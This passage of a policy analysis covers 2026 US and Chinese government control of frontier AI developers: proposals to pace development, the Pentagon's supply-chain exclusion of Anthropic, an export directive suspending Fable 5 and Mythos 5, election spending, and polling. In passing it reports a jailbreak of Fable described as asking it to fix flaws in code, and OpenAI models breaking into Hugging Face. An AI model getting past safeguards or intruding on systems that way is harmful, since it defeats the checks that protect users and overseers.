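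The second step caused the most suspicion. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly would normally risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei asked the government to consider waivers. In a reply quoted by Townhall, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel and called the plan potentially "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall adds that the fixed cost of an audit is easy for a large company to absorb but too high for a start-up. It also complains that the essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its sales grew.

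The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the independence of the evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points out that one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Most start-ups could not pay anywhere near $200 million a year, though a law might not require a contract that large.

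Writers who favour regulation were also wary of letting AI companies shape it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race down, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also argues that bank inspectors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that Amodei's proposed evaluators would lack.

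On 30 November Amodei published a second essay that answers some of these objections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but he moves from voluntary steps to an outline for a law. The Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) sets out its main demands:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
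- Government or approved outside testers would examine models, and officials could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities.

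Federal law would set a minimum that states could mostly exceed. A company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. This addresses Townhall's complaint about liability, and the power to block a model addresses Karpf's complaint about penalties.

The outline would apply to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens the claim that its purpose is to crush start-ups. At $30,000 each, the 10,000 to 100,000 chips a developer might need for a training run would cost roughly $300 million to $3 billion, so an ordinary audit is unlikely to be what keeps a newcomer out. Audits could become a barrier if Congress set a fixed threshold in computing operations, because cheaper chips would bring more small companies above it each year. The waiting period would most burden whichever company had the best model for building the next one, which critics say is Anthropic.

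Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is also testing a fourteen-day version of the waiting period. These steps set the company back, but outsiders can't tell by how much, and a delay does the least harm to a company in the lead. Amodei had asked the Senate for testing and audits in 2023, well before his critics described Anthropic as the leader, so its current position can't fully explain his views.

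The exclusion reading fits the September request for antitrust waivers fairly well and the November outline less well. Both are only what a company asked for, and capture also requires the government to agree. The White House has resisted binding rules, though Congress may prove more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. The rewritten bill closely resembles Amodei's outline, but that doesn't show who influenced whom.

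### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, its controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems unintentionally. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, but the Associated Press later named Altman. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

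The Accord's outside auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, as he noted in November, but the Accord leaves out the parts of his plan that would slow anyone down. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write industry standards. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that these standards could eventually become law. If they do, companies will have drafted the rules that bind them and their smaller competitors.

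This is equally consistent with industry capture and with the government pursuing its own interests. A president who wanted rapid growth and no bad press would have chosen much the same text without any lobbying. If a signatory breaks its promises, the government's response will be a better test. A government acting for its own reasons might impose penalties, especially if the breach threatened security, while a captured one would probably let the company revise its controls and continue.

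Five days later Trump named Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump told the group to keep the United States in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, and to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations.

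Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s description of the group's charter. The members will review the risks of AI and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and will recommend how to improve the federal response "under existing authorities". That wording directs them towards better use of the government's existing powers rather than towards a new licensing law. Clayton said they had 120 days to report, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement on 4 October.

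The Force is the clearest example of state interest among these events. An intelligence chief leads it, the Pentagon has a seat, and its stated purpose is national leadership. It also gives a voice to Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose founders are among the largest donors against AI regulation. His background is a reason to look closely at the report, but it doesn't prove that he will serve his old firm's interests.

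### Nvidia's chips and its chief executive

Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, so its sales to China set a commercial interest against a security interest. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped the company from selling a chip it had designed for China. In July, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in the Oval Office and argued that American chips should be the world standard. Within days, Nvidia announced that the administration was reversing that decision, as The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* recounts. After more months of lobbying, the administration agreed in December to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200.

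By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The department had also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. *The New York Times* found that Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

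Of these events, the chip decisions best fit the pattern of capture that weakens rules, because officials relaxed a security restriction after the affected company lobbied against it. The public argument for the change was that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are less likely to build up their own suppliers. Officials may have believed this, but they seem to have been convinced only after Huang made the case in person.

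In late October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Chinese government denies it, and the Justice Department has not reached a conclusion. Huang resigned on 11 November. Nvidia's chairman announced on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Trump had pressed them directly, and Vice President JD Vance had acted as an emissary. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC, as quoted in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

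The president changed the mind of Nvidia's own board, whereas one would expect the company to get its way if it had captured the government. In *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump*, Boyle, Green and Trentmann quote John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, who said the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House".

State interest partly explains why Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. Nvidia had lost a huge amount of market value, and its shares rose by more than 31% on the day of the announcement. Trump also worried that Huang might run a company in China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang After Trump Pressure Amid China Spy Concerns*. Yet the state had an equally strong interest in finding out whether a foreign service had compromised Huang before he returned, and the investigation was still open. The New Republic's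 *Trump Successfully Begs for Jensen Huang's Return* suggests a private motive, because Trump is Huang's friend and owns Nvidia shares. Trump says that independent advisers control his accounts. The friendship and shares don't establish why he acted, but they make the decision hard to count as a clear case of state interest. It isn't capture in the usual sense either.

The rest of the government was moving in the other direction. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. On 23 November, the day Nvidia announced Huang's return, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Huang appeared before a Senate committee on 3 December, and leaders of both parties in the House want new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Wilson's argument would predict this,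 because a scandal had drawn public attention to an issue that companies and officials used to settle quietly.

### Election money

The AI industry's largest attempt to influence Congress used super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, started in August 2025 with money from Brockman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other investors. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, compares the two.

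| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI rules | Light | Stricter |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his Democratic primary in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending on him slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million for all the primaries. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to the group.

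Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In one contested race, an allied group helped put more than $4 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Chow (2026) likewise concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories.

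Olson's argument explains Leading the Future well, but it does not predict that the side claiming to speak for the public would spend more. Public First did not need millions of small contributions to do so, because a few rich people cared enough to pay. Amodei, for example, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections, although such a gift can free other money for campaigns. Citizens who want stricter rules therefore have a well-funded ally only as long as those donors agree with them, and some of the donors own shares in a company that the rules would govern.

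Both networks spent far less than Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections for many purposes besides AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put spending by Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mostly for Republicans, and spending by Brockman and his wife at $50 million. Money on this scale can buy access to lawmakers even when the donor's candidates lose, but it doesn't guarantee politicians' loyalty. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him.

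Opponents of regulation also need less support than its advocates. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56. Unless the majority changes the Senate's rules, 41 senators can block a bill.

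## The means governments have to control developers

Because a minority of senators can block new laws, an American president who wants to control an AI company mostly has to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. The Trump administration did this twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon used procurement law to exclude the company's models from military work. In June the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that left every customer without access to two models for more than two weeks. The main laws behind these actions appear to date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

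### From reporting duties to seizure

A government can control a company without owning it. The mildest measures only give officials information, while stronger ones let them decide who may use a model or which orders a company must fill first.

| Measure | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Knowledge of training runs and safety tests | President Biden's AI order of October 2023 |
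| Pre-release testing | Its own view of what a model can do | Voluntary access under the order of June 2026 |
| Release conditions | A say in who may use a model | The Commerce directive of 12 June 2026 |
| Priority contracts | First call on a company's output | Ventilators from General Motors in 2020 |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and sometimes votes or a veto | Intel in 2025 |
| Seizure | Full control, with or without ownership | The railways in 1917 |

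The table is only roughly in order of strength. For example, a small government stake without voting rights would change a company less than an order to stop serving foreign customers.

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke used the term "soft nationalization" for the gradual build-up of such measures. They argued that the US government will tighten its control as AI models become more important, because private American companies lead in AI, advanced AI will affect military power, and the government puts military superiority first. They thought a full takeover was unlikely because the industry had drawn more than $1 trillion in private money, many AI laboratories were closely integrated into giant corporations, and ending competition might make the United States lose its lead. They also argued that officials could meet nearly all their security needs by combining lesser measures,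 such as resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, government seats on company boards, and approval before large training runs.

Their thesis is so broad that it is hard to refute, since a reporting duty and a government-appointed chief executive would both count as soft nationalization. We can, however, test the claim that control keeps growing, and the record is uneven. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop a Biden-era export rule for AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Control shrank for a year before growing quickly in 2026.

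The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) divides the process into three stages. In the first, the government gains visibility through reports, tests and security requirements. Next comes conditional permission, when officials control access to the largest training runs and some releases. In the third stage, operational integration, developers do classified work, depend on defence contracts and get priority access to chips and power. The article expects hard nationalization only if all this fails or a crisis strikes. It lists four triggers that could push Washington further:

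- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in cyberattack or biology, especially if its own developer says that general release is unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access.
- China makes a breakthrough, or proves to have joined frontier models to its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

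The stages work better as a scale than as a sequence, since Anthropic's models were running on classified networks, which belongs to the third stage, while federal testing was still voluntary. The article also predicted that confusion over who may decide on a release would probably not last through future incidents. OpenAI then disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Congress became alarmed in September, but by early December no statute had settled the question.

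The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes strong state control of AI. Its senior fellow Adam Thierer argued in 2023 that bans and pauses are futile because many countries will never give up abilities that their adversaries are developing. He called a global regulator unwise and unlikely to work, and warned that the surveillance needed to enforce worldwide limits would itself be a grave danger. He preferred existing law, professional standards and informal agreements. His argument is stronger against a worldwide ban than against domestic measures such as safety tests, which need no foreign consent and let companies continue developing AI. But he was right to worry about what officials might do with broad powers, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

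### Compelling a company to deliver

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the government allocate scarce materials and demand information from industry. The Biden administration used the information power to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. The Cairo Review argues that this established that the state is entitled to monitor frontier models.

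The Act was written to get more of a product, so it is more useful to a government that wants AI than to one that wants to stop it. Even for obtaining AI, it has gaps. Wilful disobedience carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, though an executive might take the prison term seriously. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may also refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale.

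If the Pentagon ordered a model without its usual restrictions, the developer could reply that it sells no such model and that the restrictions are among its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could answer that it was buying the same software and that a supplier should not choose the military's missions. The Act does not clearly settle which of them would be right.

The Act also does not allow the government to seize a laboratory. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

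### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

A government can also refuse to buy from a developer. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the head of an agency can exclude a technology supplier from the agency's contracts and from other contractors' work for the agency. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the conditions. The agency head must find in writing that national security requires the exclusion because of a "supply chain risk", and that no milder measure would reasonably be enough. The supplier must first get notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent. After an exclusion, the supplier has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review, which no other court can provide.

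Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It refused to let its model, Claude, be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use". The two sides also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation then under way overseas.

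On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both gave their orders on social media without citing a legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out three days later in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. On 3 March Hegseth signed a determination under the 2018 Act, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove all Anthropic products. Anthropic (2026) noted in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination until 19 March.

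The Pentagon had also invoked a second statute, section 3252 of the military code, which companies can challenge in an ordinary district court. Anthropic therefore sued in Washington and San Francisco on 9 March. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case before her went ahead. On 8 April the Washington court declined to do the same, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

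#### Two judgments

Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. National Law Review's *National Security Is “Not a Blank Check”* (2026) summarises her three grounds, each sufficient by itself:

1. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment.
2. It had in effect permanently barred the company from federal work without the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires.
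3. It had gone beyond section 3252 and acted arbitrarily.

The government's entire technical case was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, which the government later abandoned. Judge Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She made her injunction permanent and refused to delay it, but she ruled against Anthropic on one broader constitutional theory and on its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

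On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as such manipulation, even if the supplier means well. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

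The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be correct, because section 3252 requires "an adversary" and the 2018 Act does not. Their accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that they excluded a supplier over a contract term they considered essential.

The majority's most persuasive point is that a commander cannot test in advance every situation in which a model might refuse, and Claude had already refused some tasks that government users gave it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about a defence system that might "fail to engage". But the Pentagon could have dealt with much of that problem by letting the contract end and choosing another supplier, and the Act allows exclusion only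 if milder measures would not be enough.

The majority's definition also covers nearly every AI company, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The defence secretary could choose which of them to treat as a threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. She thought Congress had meant the law for dangers like sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that is open about its safety restrictions. All three judges were Republican nominees, so party alone doesn't explain the split.

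On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government told the court that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The petition appeared to be pending still in early December. In California, the government was expected to appeal, but nothing further had happened by about mid-October (National Law Review, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic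 FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*).

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but civilian agencies may use it. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). But reports earlier that month suggested that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Pentagon had punished Anthropic but had not obtained the permission it originally wanted.

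The case also shows that a government able to control a developer may use that power to loosen safety restrictions. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what Claude could do, but Anthropic wanted to keep two of the existing ones.

Courts can restrain such uses of power, but slowly. Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the final judgments took 171 days in California and 200 in Washington. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in 200 days. Such a delay hurts whichever side lost the provisional ruling.

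### Testing by consent

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, frontier developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials test it against classified benchmarks and keep the company's information confidential. The order rejects any requirement for a licence or advance approval, so a developer can decline and release the model anyway. The White House had withdrawn a first version in late May, and The Cairo Review sees the slightly modified text that followed as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

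Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access and constant consultation about major launches, so companies may not feel free to decline. This expectation can work almost like a rule for a company that has valuable contracts or needs export licences, but it gives the company no standard to meet and no decision to appeal against. Even the existing arrangements were politically sensitive. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, then removed it shortly afterwards.

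Submitting to tests does not guarantee that a developer will be protected from later intervention. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked for weeks with the US government, Britain's testing institute and private groups, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department later intervened despite this testing.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

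Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The company released Fable to the general public with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those it employed. The company disabled both models for all users.

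According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get past its safeguards. Based on what officials said and a report it believed they had relied on, the company described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

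Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By 26 June the government had let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos again, according to MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and general access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that does not identify a flaw or a repair.

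#### The likely legal basis

According to Just Security, the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign persons. Access by a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The department can also privately send a company an "is-informed" letter, requiring a licence for activities the department thinks may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

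Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Before this order, there was no known case of it using export powers against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere, including citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States.

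If the letter relied on the power over weapons of mass destruction, it is unclear how a method of finding ordinary software flaws would fall under that power. Anthropic might have had trouble getting a judge to decide this, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual court review of agencies, though constitutional challenges remain possible. Export law therefore gives a company less protection than the procurement law that Anthropic was already fighting over.

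Some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out again. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion when he wrote, two days after the directive, that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to expel the company. But the government restored access to Mythos first for people who defend critical infrastructure, and it dropped the controls after 18 days. Both actions fit a real security concern better than a plan to ruin Anthropic. The unpublished letter might settle which motive was behind the directive.

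#### How far the power reaches

The directive took effect within hours on a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. It is the clearest evidence that the US government can halt the use of a frontier model. But it cut off all users, including Americans, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find out which of their users were foreign nationals and whether their software passed data to a controlled model. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the same order would leave Americans with access.

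Export controls would also be an awkward way to prevent superintelligence. They don't forbid American citizens from training a model in an American data centre, though barring foreign employees from access could slow a laboratory that relies on them. The rules also generally exempt technology that is already public, so they barely restrict a model whose weights anyone can download. The Cairo Review argues that sudden intervention makes such models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because Washington can't switch them off.

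The same article points to a private source of control, the cloud companies that rent computing power to developers. Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models and whose parent company invests in Anthropic, reportedly told officials about the possible jailbreak. A cloud company can see some misuse before the government does, and can cut off a customer without a court order. Officials may therefore gain influence over several developers by persuading one supplier.

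### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so a developer could claim payment for its methods as well as its buildings. Buying a hypothetical developer worth $1 trillion would cost about as much as the US armed forces spend in a year. By contrast, the government usually owes nothing for a rule that only reduces a company's value. Because officials can often get what they want by setting conditions on a release, they have a strong financial reason to avoid ownership.

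They would also need authority from Congress. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because he lacked it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, comes closest to preparing for a takeover, but under its clause on "potential nationalization or other strategic measures," the Energy Department would only propose options, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry one out. The Cairo Review finds the same phrase in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning. Planning in advance who should run a seized laboratory and how to keep its staff could still save weeks in an emergency.

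A government can also buy part of a company. Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI developers in early June 2026. The US government had acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake on those terms would give taxpayers part of an AI company's profits but officials little power over its models.

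The United States took a different kind of share, called a "golden share", when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. It lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, without the government owning a large part of the company. A golden share in an AI developer could let the president veto the release of a model or the start of a training run, which would be a powerful tool for safety if the president wanted to use it that way.

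A stake like the one in Intel may instead make a government less willing to impose limits on a developer. If it held 10% of a developer and a safety rule cut the company's value by $100 billion, the government's stake would lose $10 billion on paper. Governments already have some interest in AI profits because they tax them, but a falling share price would be a more visible loss.

### How China steers its laboratories

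Beijing could probably nationalise its AI companies overnight, as many people in Washington assume, but it has less need to because officials can influence developers through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, state customers and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. Steps that an American developer may take voluntarily before a release are often compulsory in China, though the Chinese rules focus particularly on political content.

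The Chinese state can also gain significant rights over a company by buying a very small stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. Beijing can act very fast. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin.

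Official policy nonetheless protects private ownership. A 2025 law reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy, and the slogan "self-reliant and controllable" means less dependence on foreigners, which doesn't require the state to own every laboratory. The Chinese government wants AI used throughout industry and public services, and it needs many competing companies for that as well as a few military projects.

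The Chinese government can order a laboratory to cooperate but can't order it to be inventive. Frontier work needs contact with researchers abroad, freedom to try ideas that may fail, and engineers who could find jobs elsewhere. A nationalised laboratory could have all the state's computing power and still fall behind if its best people left or spent their time writing reports for officials. Cheng and Katzke saw a similar danger for the United States and expected its policymakers to fear that nationalisation would slow innovation.

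Both governments thus have reasons to leave laboratories in private hands while they tighten control. They differ mostly in what happens when a company objects. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand, sued, won in one court and lost in another, and kept selling its models to the public for most of the dispute. A Chinese developer could hardly expect to do the same. Beijing could therefore stop a dangerous project more easily if its leaders decided to, but people inside a Chinese company would have less power to stop one that the leaders wanted.

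## Voters, elections and legislatures

American voters can replace the officials who hold these powers, and legislators can create new powers. How much either group does will depend partly on what the public wants done about superhuman machines.

### What people say about superhuman AI

Most polls ask about "AI", and many respondents are probably thinking of chatbots. In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette instead asked 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

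Other pollsters asked about delays and bans. The earliest of the surveys below is *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared several wordings. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a poll by Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm. Politico hired Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with the American campaign group, for a view from outside the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives the details of that poll.

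| Pollster and sample | Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely US voters | 10–11 June 2026 | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
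| Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely US voters | Published 9 Sept 2026 | Do you support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | 13–15 Sept 2026 | Is AI good enough now, so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue for its benefits? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |

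Fewer people want a permanent ban than the first and third rows may suggest. 30% of the public thought superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. About half of the 64% would therefore accept it after proof of safety. Data for Progress asked about a pause and a ban together, so someone who wanted only one might still have said yes.

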